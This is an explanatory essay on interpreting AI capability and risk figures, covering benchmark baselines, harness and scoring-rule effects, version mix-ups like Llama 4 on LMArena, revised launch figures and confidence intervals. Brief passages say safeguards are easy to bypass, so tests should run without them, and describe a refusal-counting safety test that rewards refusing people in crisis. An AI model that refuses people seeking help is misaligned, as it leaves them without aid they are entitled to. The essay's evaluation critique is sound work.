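# How AI developers report capability and risk figures, and what context the figures need

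## What does a reader need to know to interpret a reported figure?

AI developers publish figures on the share of test questions a model answered correctly, the level of danger they think it has reached, and the number of times something went wrong in testing or use. Businesses choose between models partly based on these figures, and lawmakers have begun to rely on them too. A figure is often a single percentage, but the test behind it involves many choices. How much a reader can learn from the figure depends on how many of those choices the developer reports with it.

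### Where the figures appear and who uses them

The main source is the model report, also called a model card or system card, which a developer publishes, usually at release, to describe a model's tests, limits and safety decisions. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the format, proposing that developers attach a record of one or two pages to each model they release. Commercial face-recognition systems had been failing disproportionately on darker-skinned women, and the proposed record would break results down by group so that buyers could see such gaps beforehand. Current reports are much longer. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the chapter on severe risks starts on page 71, after chapters on topics including health advice, hallucinations and alignment.

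Developers usually also publish a blog post with tables of scores when they launch a model. These posts are partly advertising. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, opens by promising "a new standard for professional work" and includes sections on pricing and availability alongside those on safety.

Developers publish risk reports on a schedule rather than when they launch a model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues for these reports when a company uses powerful models internally, because the risk continues between releases and new laws call for periodic assessments. Developers publish incident disclosures after something has gone wrong. For example, according to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic mentioned "our own incidents" when it explained why it had hardened its test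 environments and temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access.

Mitchell and colleagues expected model cards to serve software developers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a model, policymakers, and people affected by a model's output. Reported figures have since gained other uses and readers. NIST, the US standards agency, addresses its statistical work on benchmark scores to procurers as well as engineers. Under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models carry systemic risk (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025). Test results can also affect funding. *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that poor results on a US military speech-transcription test in 1987 helped cause a long shortage of AI funding.

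Hardly any readers of reported figures ran the tests themselves, and results often reach them without the context they need. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes this as "leaving critical interpretive work to those least well positioned to perform it".

### Scores, decisions and counts

Developers report three kinds of figure, and each goes wrong in its own way.

A capability score measures how well a model did on a set of tasks. The tasks usually form a benchmark, a fixed set with a scoring rule, so people can run the same test on many models. Eriksson and colleagues distinguish the dataset (inputs paired with the desired outputs) from the metric (the rule that turns a model's answers into one number). Changing either can change the score, even if the benchmark keeps the same name.

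A threshold decision is a judgement about such evidence. The developer first describes a risk threshold, the level of dangerous capability at which it will add safeguards or restrict a model, and later announces whether the model has reached it. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's decisions that both of its November 2026 models meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for biology and chemistry, but only Astra meets High for AI self-improvement. Somebody has to weigh several tests to reach each decision. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has separate sections for the evaluations behind High and Critical biological capability and for "additional informational assessments".

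An incident count is the number of incidents that occurred in testing or ordinary use. Dividing it by a denominator, such as the number of users, messages or test runs, gives a rate. The denominator should reflect exposure, meaning the amount of use or testing in which an incident could have happened. Without it, a reader can't tell whether twelve incidents occurred in a thousand test runs, which would be alarming, or in ten million, which might not be.

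### An invented example: 60% on a virology test

In this invented example, a model report contains the sentence "The model scored 60% on a virology test." Without more context, most people will probably read 60% like a school mark and conclude that the model's performance was mediocre.

A reader also needs to know how many questions the test had. If it had 50, each question is worth two percentage points. A model that scores 60% got 30 right, and a rival that scores 62% got one more.

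The reader also needs to know the chance score, which is the average someone who knows no virology would get by guessing. Here it is 25%. Suppose the model, which scored 60%, knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. Then k + 0.25(1 − k) = 0.60, so k is about 0.47. This estimate is crude, because partial knowledge also helps in ruling out wrong options. On a true-or-false test, where guessing earns 50%, the same 60% would imply that the model knew only a fifth of the answers.

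Virologists who took the test averaged 52%. This changes how to interpret the model's score more than any detail so far, because it shows that the test is hard and that the model did better than the experts despite its seemingly mediocre score. The virologists' average is a baseline, a result to compare the model's score with. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti argue in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) that scores in isolation may mean little to readers, and that expert performance is usually the easiest comparison to interpret in chemistry and biology.

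The developer's previous model scored 58%, or 29 questions. The new model answered one more question correctly, so any danger the score indicates existed before the launch. A reader might now worry about the level of capability but not the trend.

Then comes the answer format. The model had to pick one answer out of four. The virologists took a harder version, in which several answers may be right and only the complete set earns the point. Their 52% and the model's 60% therefore belong to different tests. Suppose the developer reruns both models on the harder version, and the new one scores 46% and the old one 34%. Both earlier conclusions fall: the new model is below the experts, and it has gained six questions on its predecessor, a gain that the easier format had hidden. Blind guessing has become nearly worthless as well, since four options allow 15 possible sets of answers and a random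 pick succeeds about 7% of the time. (Reed and colleagues describe a real virology test where the choice of format similarly hid one model's lead over another.)

The model's safeguards were on in all of these tests. In the harder version, the model refused 8 of the 50 questions as dangerous, and the scoring rule counts a refusal as a wrong answer. The developer now tests a copy without the refusal training, which answers 5 of those 8 correctly and otherwise scores the same. Its score of 28 out of 50, or 56%, puts the model above the virologists again.

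| Test version | Blind guessing | Previous model | New model | Virologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer out of four, safeguards on | 25% | 58% | 60% | no result |
| All correct answers, safeguards on | about 7% | 34% | 46% | 52% |
| All correct answers, safeguards off | about 7% | no result | 56% | 52% |

A developer could truthfully report any of the three numbers in the new model's column, and which one a reader needs depends on the risk they are concerned about. The 46% is closer to what an ordinary user would get, and the 56% is closer to what someone who had bypassed the safeguards would get. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, recommend testing with and without safeguards, because many safeguards are fairly easy to bypass and a test that leaves them on may understate what a determined attacker could get from the model.

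Finally, a reader needs the confidence interval, a range computed from the data that shows how far chance could have moved the result. For a share p of n questions, the standard error is roughly the square root of p(1 − p)/n. With p at 0.56 and n at 50, that comes to 0.07. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side, so it runs from 42% to 70%. The virologists' 52% falls within this range, so the result isn't enough to tell whether the model beats them. (Their average also has an interval, which is wide if only a handful of people took part.) With 500 questions, the margin would shrink from 14 points to a little over 4. But the interval only accounts for chance in which questions ended up on the test, so a bigger test wouldn't correct for testing conditions such as a mismatched answer format or uncounted refusals.

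### Six questions to ask of a figure

The successive readings of that 60% turned on a few questions, most of which carry over to threshold decisions and incident counts.

- What does the figure measure? "Virology" might mean recalling facts or working out why an experiment failed. Well-known benchmark names can be just as loose. Reuel and colleagues take the claim that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH and trace it to the accuracy score on one member of a family of tests, MATH-500, as the firm Artificial Analysis presents it.
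- Under what conditions? Besides the answer format and the safeguards, this takes in the harness, the software around a model during a test, which gives it instructions, tools and memory (another name is scaffold). It also takes in elicitation, the effort that testers made to draw out the model's best performance, for example by trying different prompts or allowing repeated attempts. A low score can come from a weak model or from weak elicitation. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, complain that even when laboratories report the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools or settings.
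- Compared with what? Common baselines are human experts, an earlier model, chance, and people working without AI. The word "expert" needs unpacking too, since a microbiologist may be a beginner in virology.
- Out of how many? For a score, the denominator is the number of questions or tasks, including any that the testers left out. For an incident count it is some measure of exposure.
- How certain is it? A score can come with an interval. A threshold decision cannot in the same sense, but the developer can still disclose how close the call was and whether its own reviewers disagreed.
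- Who reported it? First-party results come from the model's developer and third-party results from anyone else. Developers have a lot riding on their scores: Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. Outside checks are rare. In the records that Reuel and colleagues collected on 5,816 models, only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results diverged by more than a 5% threshold in about half the cases. Differences in test conditions may explain much of that, so it isn't evidence of dishonesty.

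IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), for example, relays OpenAI's statement that Astra scored 5.5 percentage points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, at about 5% of Fable's estimated cost per task. The benchmark consists of multi-step professional assignments and gives partial credit, so a model can earn points on assignments it doesn't finish properly. OpenAI ran Astra at a reasoning setting called "xhigh" and compared it with Fable at its maximum setting. The extra reasoning probably helped Fable's score, if anything, but it tends to raise the cost per task, which OpenAI's claim also compares.

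The two scores also cover different numbers of tasks. Astra's covers all 122, while Fable's covers 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine that had used a fallback model. Those nine tasks make up 7.4% of the test, so Fable's score on the full set could fall anywhere in a range 7.4 points wide, depending on how it would have done on them. That range is wider than Astra's reported lead of 5.5 points. Astra may well be ahead, since Fable could just as easily have done badly on the missing tasks, but the 5.5-point figure is more precise than the comparison supports.

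### A good report of a bad test

Even a report that answers all six questions in full may describe a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can satisfy STREAM, their proposed reporting standard, even if its tests are highly flawed, as long as it gives outsiders enough information to see the flaws. They warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. Sometimes a developer runs a careful test but describes it in only two lines, and outsiders can't tell it from a careless one.

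The quality of a test depends largely on construct validity, which is whether the test measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends that benchmark designers first define what they want to measure, measure only that, and prepare for contamination (test questions ending up in a model's training data). Ryan relays Anthropic's example of a safety test that counts refusals, which would give the highest score to a model that refuses every question about suicide, including those from people in crisis who need to be directed to help. Even if a report gave the refusal rate with a sound confidence interval and full test conditions, the test would still reward the wrong behaviour.

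Good reporting can show when a benchmark has too few cases of one kind to support conclusions about it. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, yields an overall score that developers quote for their models. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) picks out the 332 conversations about mental health and breaks them down by subject. Postpartum depression accounts for 26.8% of them, suicidal crisis for 4.5%, and psychosis for 0.9%, or three conversations. The models' mental health scores were between 0.034 lower and 0.047 higher than their overall scores on a scale from 0 to 1, so the overall score was a reasonable guide to mental health as a whole. But it is almost no use to a clinic that treats psychosis, and nobody could have known that from the score alone.

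## Why can one model get different scores on the same test?

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the nonprofit ARC Prize published two scores for it on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both scores were correct. The model and the games were the same, but the software connecting them was different. A score also depends on the answer format, the scoring rule, which copy of the model is tested, and luck.

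### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. A model has to find out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning, and it scores higher if it needs few moves compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness is deliberately minimal and is the same for every company's models. It lets a model carry forward notes to itself, and the model chooses what to write in them. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. It also condenses the older part of a long game instead of losing it, which OpenAI calls compaction.

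OpenAI had explained why these features matter about five weeks earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. When its engineers examined Sol's attempts, they saw that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see a list of its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest moves. With retained reasoning and compaction switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

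ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, changing the effort setting moved the score by as much as 45 points, and "none" scored higher than "low". In the Provider Adapter, the setting hardly affected the score. The two headline figures come from different effort levels, max for the 62.7% and high for the 99.9%, but comparing both at max only narrows the gap from 37 points to 36. The 99.9% result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

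The table in OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, puts Astra's 99.9% in the same row as 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote, Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. TNW's own launch coverage had repeated the comparison without that caveat. On the Standard harness, Astra leads Sol by 55 points rather than 92, which is still a large improvement for one generation of models. The comparison with Opus 5 is shakier, because TNW also reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. A reader can conclude that Astra does much better than Opus 5 with minimal software, but the row doesn't show how far ahead it would be if both models had good software.

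### Prompts, tools and hosting companies

Most benchmarks have no official body that runs every model in the same way. Developers and independent testers each write their own version of the test software. The research organisation Epoch AI runs many benchmarks, and its *Why benchmarking is hard* measures how much these choices affect scores.

GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Popular testing programs word the instructions differently and use different default values for temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Epoch tried several combinations on one of OpenAI's open models and got average scores between 74% and 80%. The differences weren't statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when Epoch kept the implementation the same, although The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry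 keeps using them anyway* presents the spread as an effect of the configuration. Epoch also found that developers' own GPQA-Diamond scores match those of independent testers. The wording of the prompt is therefore probably a minor concern for a simple test and a recent reasoning model.

Agentic tests, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, are more sensitive to the test setup. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software, changing the scaffold shifted scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model. Since the scaffold supplies the tools and instructions, switching it changes several things at once.

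For open models, the company that hosts the model can matter even more. Anyone can download such a model and sell access to it, and testers often use one of these hosts. Going by The Decoder's reading of a chart from Epoch AI, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond with the best hosts and below 40% with the worst. Some hosts scored lower because they rejected requests when too many arrived at once, and others because they cut answers off early. Epoch AI retried each question up to three times and counted it as wrong if the request still failed. It chose this rule to compare hosts and doesn't normally use it for the scores on its website. The 40-point range measures the reliability of the service as much as anything about GLM-4.6, but an outside tester who didn't notice the errors would publish the low figure as the model's score. The problem is worst for new models, because hosts take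 time to fix their bugs and testers want results immediately.

The interface or hosting service used to reach a model can also affect how well it performs. The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, between its own interface and the generic one that many testers use. In Epoch's tests, the effort setting for one OpenAI model did not reach Amazon's hosting service. The model therefore performed the same at all three effort levels, and a report that listed them as separate conditions would have been wrong.

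### One harness for every model, or the best one for each?

OpenAI justifies tuned settings by arguing that they match how people use its models. It trains its models to keep their reasoning and deploys them that way in ChatGPT, so a test that discards the reasoning measures behavior most users will never encounter. The argument is stronger when a test is meant to detect danger. A capable attacker would use the best software available, and a low score from a generic harness could make a model look safer than it is. Someone who saw only Sol's 13.3% on the public games could easily have concluded that it was bad at learning from experience, when the harness was erasing much of what it had learned.

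The main argument for a common harness is that without one, nobody can tell how much of a model's lead comes from the model and how much from the engineers who built its harness. Epoch AI also warns that customising a harness for each model invites "hill-climbing", in which testers keep adjusting it until the score on that particular test goes up. ARC Prize has a further reason, based on what it wants to measure. It thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the minimal interface, deciding for itself what to write down.

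The hill-climbing worry seems fairly weak for Astra. OpenAI says its two settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, and TNW agrees that any developer can switch them on through documented features. The worry would be much stronger for a harness that contained hints about the games. PRO-LONG, an advanced harness that ARC Prize also tried, falls between these two cases. It let Astra write and run code, and Astra wrote maze solvers and other small programs for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

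However, a common harness doesn't affect all models equally. Discarding reasoning between moves hurts a model trained to rely on that reasoning more than one that isn't, so some of the gap between two models on the Standard harness may reflect how well it suits each of them. Epoch recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading commercial products to find out what the best systems can do. ARC Prize has since written both conditions into its testing policy, with separate, labelled results. Reporting both seems right where a tester has the resources, because a buyer comparing two models and a safety team looking for the upper limit of one model need different numbers.

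### Answer formats and scoring rules

Two testers can use identical software and still get different scores because they ask for different kinds of answer. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI's report on its model o3 used a version in which the model picks one answer from a list. In that version, o3 tied with the earlier o1 at 59%, as Reed and colleagues describe. SecureBio then tested both models in the format it recommends, where a model has to identify every correct answer, and o3 led by nine points, with 44% to o1's 35%.

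The harder format can make a difference between models easier to see. Suppose a question has six statements and a model judges each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all six right with probability 0.9⁶, or 53%. If a newer model judges each statement correctly 93% of the time, its score rises to 65%, so a gain of three points per statement becomes a gain of 12 points per question. Real judgements aren't independent, so the actual effect will differ, but requiring every answer to be right generally lowers scores and can spread them out.

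The format may not explain all of the change in the o1 and o3 scores. OpenAI used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions, and SecureBio ran the second comparison itself. SecureBio published the recommended format after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it.

Later reports still use different versions of the same test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the recommended format, with four to ten statements per question and credit only for an exact match. But it leaves out the 172 questions that require images, so its results cover only 107 of the 279. Experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions. o3's 59% came from a much easier version, so comparing the two figures would make o3 seem nearly three times as good as the experts. The Beam report warns readers not to treat its results as scores on the full benchmark.

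Scoring the same work by a different rule can produce an even wider gap. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim using receipts, emails and bank records. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the original tests, completed 20.6% of them. Three months later, OpenAI's launch post reported a score of 72.6% for Astra on OSWorld 2.0. A reader comparing the two figures would conclude that computer use had improved by 52 points over the summer.

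The different scores come from different scoring rules, which *RSIAgent* (2026) gives as formulas. Suppose a test has N tasks and the model earns a share sᵢ of the credit on task i, from 0 to 1. The partial score is the average share as a percentage, 100 × (s₁ + … + s_N)/N. The binary score is the percentage of tasks with sᵢ = 1, so a partly finished task earns no credit. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. If a model missed one of 27 equally weighted checkpoints in every task, its partial score would be about 96% and its binary score would be zero.

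| Model | Tasks completed in full | Partial score | Tasks in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026 | 20.6% | 54.8% | all 108 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's launch post | not listed | 65.7% | offline subset |
| Claude Opus 5, in OpenAI's launch post | not listed | 70.2% | offline subset |
| GPT-6 Astra, in OpenAI's launch post | not listed | 72.6% | offline subset |

The right comparison for Astra's 72.6% is therefore Opus 4.8's 54.8%, which cuts the apparent improvement from 52 points to about 18. Even this comparison is rough, because OpenAI used an August release of the benchmark and only the tasks that work without internet access, of which *RSIAgent* counts 82. OpenAI labels its figure as a partial score on the offline set, which is informative to readers who know those terms. OpenAI adds in its footnotes that Anthropic's model report for Claude Fable 5.1 used modified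 tasks and grading, which is a third set of conditions for the same benchmark.

The choice of scoring rule can even change which of two models ranks higher. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports that its largest model, Qwen-CUA-Max, completed 21.2% of tasks and scored 53.3% with partial credit. It was slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 on completed tasks and slightly behind on partial credit. The lead on completed tasks is smaller than one task out of 108, so neither ranking is strong evidence that one model is better.

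Both scoring rules have legitimate uses. *OSWorld 2.0* added partial credit because pass-or-fail scoring gives the same zero to an agent that achieves nothing and one that misses a final check. Partial credit can show progress on the longest tasks, which agents almost never finish. But a company that wants its expense claims filed would learn more from the completion rate, which is still the benchmark's primary measure.

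Testers also have to decide how to score a task when the test itself breaks. *RSIAgent* reports that one of its 82 tasks failed during setup and had no valid score, and that the researchers counted it as zero. Another team might have excluded the task, which would have raised the average slightly without any change in the agent's work.

### Which copy of the model took the test?

A model's name may cover several versions. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people vote for which of two models' answers they prefer. Meta's announcement, which a commenter quoted on thezvi's blog, attributed the rating to "an experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download.

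LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons. It said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental model was customised to appeal to human voters, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). The experimental model gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The released version came 32nd when LMArena tested it, as a user's post in Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* pointed out. Several higher-ranked models had been available for some time.

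Meta had a partial defence. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena didn't specifically forbid customised models and that the name Meta submitted ended in "Experimental". Meta told The Verge that it tests many versions of its models. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Meta also denied artificially boosting its scores by using an internal version.

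As he was leaving Meta, its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had improved its scores by choosing a different model for each benchmark, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. His claim is broader than LMArena's evidence, which concerns a single leaderboard. LeCun was leaving to found his own AI company, so he may have had reasons to distance himself from Llama 4, but he was also a very senior employee. LMArena's evidence doesn't depend on his account, because the site tested the released version and published its rank.

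Smaller differences between versions are routine. OpenAI says in its launch post for Astra that the version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary ChatGPT chats differs slightly from the one in the post's table, and that its research environment may produce slightly different output from the public product. These notes identify what OpenAI tested, but not how large the difference is.

OpenAI's post also shows how many candidate figures a developer can have for one model. Forlini compared archived copies of the page and found that several numbers changed within hours of publication. Astra's rate on an internal hallucination benchmark went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Sol's score on a new cybersecurity test went from 5.5% to 11.5%, and OpenAI explained that the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. On the FrontierMath Tier 4 benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8%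 to 78% and then rose to 83%. (OpenAI's page later returned to 5.5% for Sol and 87.8% for Fable.)

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation scores vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact copy of the model, the scaffold and the run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more suspicious. They pointed out that a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions, and that doing so helps its marketing. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic's models, which counts against the idea that OpenAI was only trying to make Astra look good. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by late changes, but he wants companies to state what changed in the test whenever they revise a number. Such a note would have let readers judge each revision themselves.

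### How much of a score is luck?

Even with every setting fixed, a score from a short test is uncertain. The standard error in the virology example is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of questions, so halving the error takes four times as many questions.

If a model solves 5 of 15 problems, or 33%, the standard error is √(0.333 × 0.667/15), or about 0.12. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 10% to 57%. This method works badly when the number of problems is small or the success rate is near 0 or 1. If a model solves 0 of 15 problems, the method gives a standard error of zero, even though 15 failures don't prove that the model could never succeed.

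The Wilson interval avoids this. Instead of taking the observed share as the truth and asking how far results would vary around it, it asks which true success rates are compatible with the observed share. With z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, its endpoints are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For a score of 5 out of 15, the interval runs from about 15% to 58%, so a model that can solve a sixth of such problems and one that can solve more than half could both plausibly get this score. For 0 out of 15, the interval runs from 0% to about 20%. This matters a great deal if the 15 problems are steps towards a cyberattack and a developer wants to report that its model can't do them.

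Comparing two models takes a different calculation, such as Fisher's exact test. Suppose one model completes a simulated cyberattack in 6 of 10 runs and another in 3 of 10. The test assumes that the models are equally good, so the nine successes were equally likely to fall on any of the 20 runs. Of the 167,960 ways to choose nine runs out of 20, 62,120 give one of the models six or more successes. Nine successes would therefore split at least this unevenly between two equally good models 37% of the time (p = 0.37). Researchers usually want less than 5% before they call a difference statistically significant.

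The models may still differ, because ten runs each are too few to tell. If the success rates stayed at 60% and 30%, p would fall to about 0.11 with 20 runs per model and to about 0.04 with 30. Runs of long agentic tasks are expensive, so testers often can't do as many as they want. ARC Prize's policy is to base each score on a single run. This may explain why Astra's results in the Provider Adapter vary between 96.7% and 99.9% without rising steadily with effort, although real differences between the settings could also be the cause.

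Picking the best of several results adds an upward bias on top of the noise. In its launch post, OpenAI says its scores "are the maximum at any effort". If six settings are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score will on average be about 2.5 points above the model's true level. An ordinary confidence interval around that score won't correct for this, because it is calculated as if there were no other scores to pick from. Before the launch, journalists received a draft of OpenAI's post with 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, which is also ARC Prize's Provider Adapter result at max effort. ARC Prize's 99.9% is the result at high effort. The revision may simply have replaced one setting's score with the best setting's score.

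### These questions, or questions of this kind?

Before calculating a confidence interval, a tester has to decide what to estimate. Suppose a model takes a 198-question test many times and always gets the same 150 questions right. Its accuracy on this test is 75.8%, with no uncertainty. But its accuracy on questions of the same kind in general is uncertain, because a different 198 questions might have been easier or harder for it. As an estimate of that general accuracy, 75.8% has a standard error of about three percentage points and a 95% interval from roughly 70% to 82%.

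*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published as NIST AI 800-3) calls the first quantity benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Repeating the test improves estimates of both by averaging out the model's inconsistency on individual questions, but some uncertainty about generalized accuracy remains because the test has only 198 questions. Buyers and safety teams usually care about generalized accuracy, because customers and attackers won't limit themselves to the benchmark's questions.

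The report recommends a technique that is common in other fields, the generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability a and each question has a difficulty d, and the probability P of a correct answer follows from the difference between them:

log(P/(1 − P)) = a − d.

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. The method estimates abilities and difficulties together from all the models' answers. It treats the test questions as a sample from a wider population of questions, and typically assumes that the difficulties in that population follow a bell curve. Testers can then use the estimated spread of difficulties to calculate how a model would do across that population, including on questions it hasn't been asked.

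Keller and colleagues tried this on simulated data and on results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. These were GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (which covers several languages). The choice of method hardly changed the average scores, but it did change the intervals. On GPQA-Diamond, according to NIST's summary, the usual formula gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy. For generalized accuracy, its intervals were valid but wider than necessary, and the mixed model gave the narrowest. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In such a case, a developer could correctly claim that its model had beaten a rival on the test, but the result would not be enough to conclude that the model was better at science.

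The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. If the difficulties don't follow the assumed pattern, the intervals may be wrong, although testers can partly check the pattern against the data. Benchmark authors also choose their questions deliberately, so a benchmark represents the questions that the same process of writing and selection would produce. Those may be quite different from what people ask a model at work, and no formula solves that problem.

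The method can also separate two kinds of variation that an average doesn't show. A set of the tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables of data and the other asking whether an argument is logically valid. On the table problems, the models tended to get consistent results when a question was repeated, but did much better on some questions than on others. On the logic problems, their results varied more when a question was repeated and less from one question to another. For a user, the first pattern means that the model will keep failing certain problems, while the second means that asking again may produce a different answer.

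The estimated difficulties were only weakly related to GPQA-Diamond's own difficulty labels. NIST suggests that people and language models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people.

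## What should a score be compared with?

Readers need a baseline to judge whether a model is good at something, even when its score is precise. The choice of baseline determines which question they can answer with the score.

### Chance, earlier models and competitors

Chance is the easiest baseline to calculate, since it requires only the number of answer options. If a model scores close to chance, the test provides no evidence that the model knows the subject. Scoring above chance proves little, though, because a first-year student would probably do that too. On open-ended tasks such as fixing a bug, blind guessing almost never works, so chance is not a useful comparison.

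Comparing a model's score with that of the developer's previous model shows how much has changed. This can be one of the fairest comparisons, because the developer can run both models with the same software and settings. But it doesn't show how capable either model is, and it can obscure a large total gain. If five successive models each score four points higher than the last, every launch report can truthfully describe a small improvement while the score rises by 20 points overall.

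A competitor's score helps a buyer choose if both models were tested under similar conditions, but harnesses and effort settings often differ too much for that. In a safety report, the same comparison can show whether a release adds to existing danger. If a rival's public model does equally well on a test of hacking skill, withholding the new one may do little to protect people. But every developer can make this argument by pointing at the others, and then nobody asks whether the level of danger they share is acceptable.

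### Gemini 2.5 Pro against its predecessors and against experts

Google DeepMind's June 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemistry and biology test scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that the new model did somewhat better on each test, but, as Reed and colleagues point out, it was much less clear whether the model had reached a worrying level.

They redrew the chart to include human experts' scores from three earlier studies. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Google's numbers hadn't changed, but the chart, which had shown steady progress, now showed a model at roughly expert level or above. That matters for safety because developers can treat a score below the experts' as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Gemini's scores could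 no longer serve as that evidence, although beating experts on a written test doesn't prove that a model is dangerous.

In one of the six comparisons, the virology test, the experts took a harder format than Gemini. The experts had to select every correct answer, while Gemini had to pick only one, so the chart probably overstates Gemini's performance relative to the experts'. Reed and colleagues say so in their caption, but a reader who looks only at the bars could easily miss it.

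Google's report, OpenAI's report on o3 and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 all gave results for nominally the same virology test, but none included both labelled confidence intervals and a human baseline. Google's left out the experts' score, and the other two lacked labelled intervals.

### Which humans?

Developers and researchers often claim that a model has reached "human-level" or "superhuman" performance, but such claims depend on who the humans were and what they had to do. In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from AI evaluations, using a checklist they based on measurement research in fields including psychology, economics and political science. In their plain-language summary, they conclude that most of the comparisons "aren't very trustworthy", often because too few people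 took part or because the people and the AI systems did different tasks.

The effect of the first fault, a small sample, is easy to underestimate. Suppose five virologists average 52% on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 points between their scores. The standard error of the average is 15/√5, or 6.7 points. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.8 standard errors to each side, from 33% to 71%. A model that scores 60% beats the average of these five, but virologists in general might well average more than 60%. With 50 virologists and the same spread, the interval would narrow to between 48% and 56%, and the model's lead would be stronger evidence that it outperforms the average virologist.

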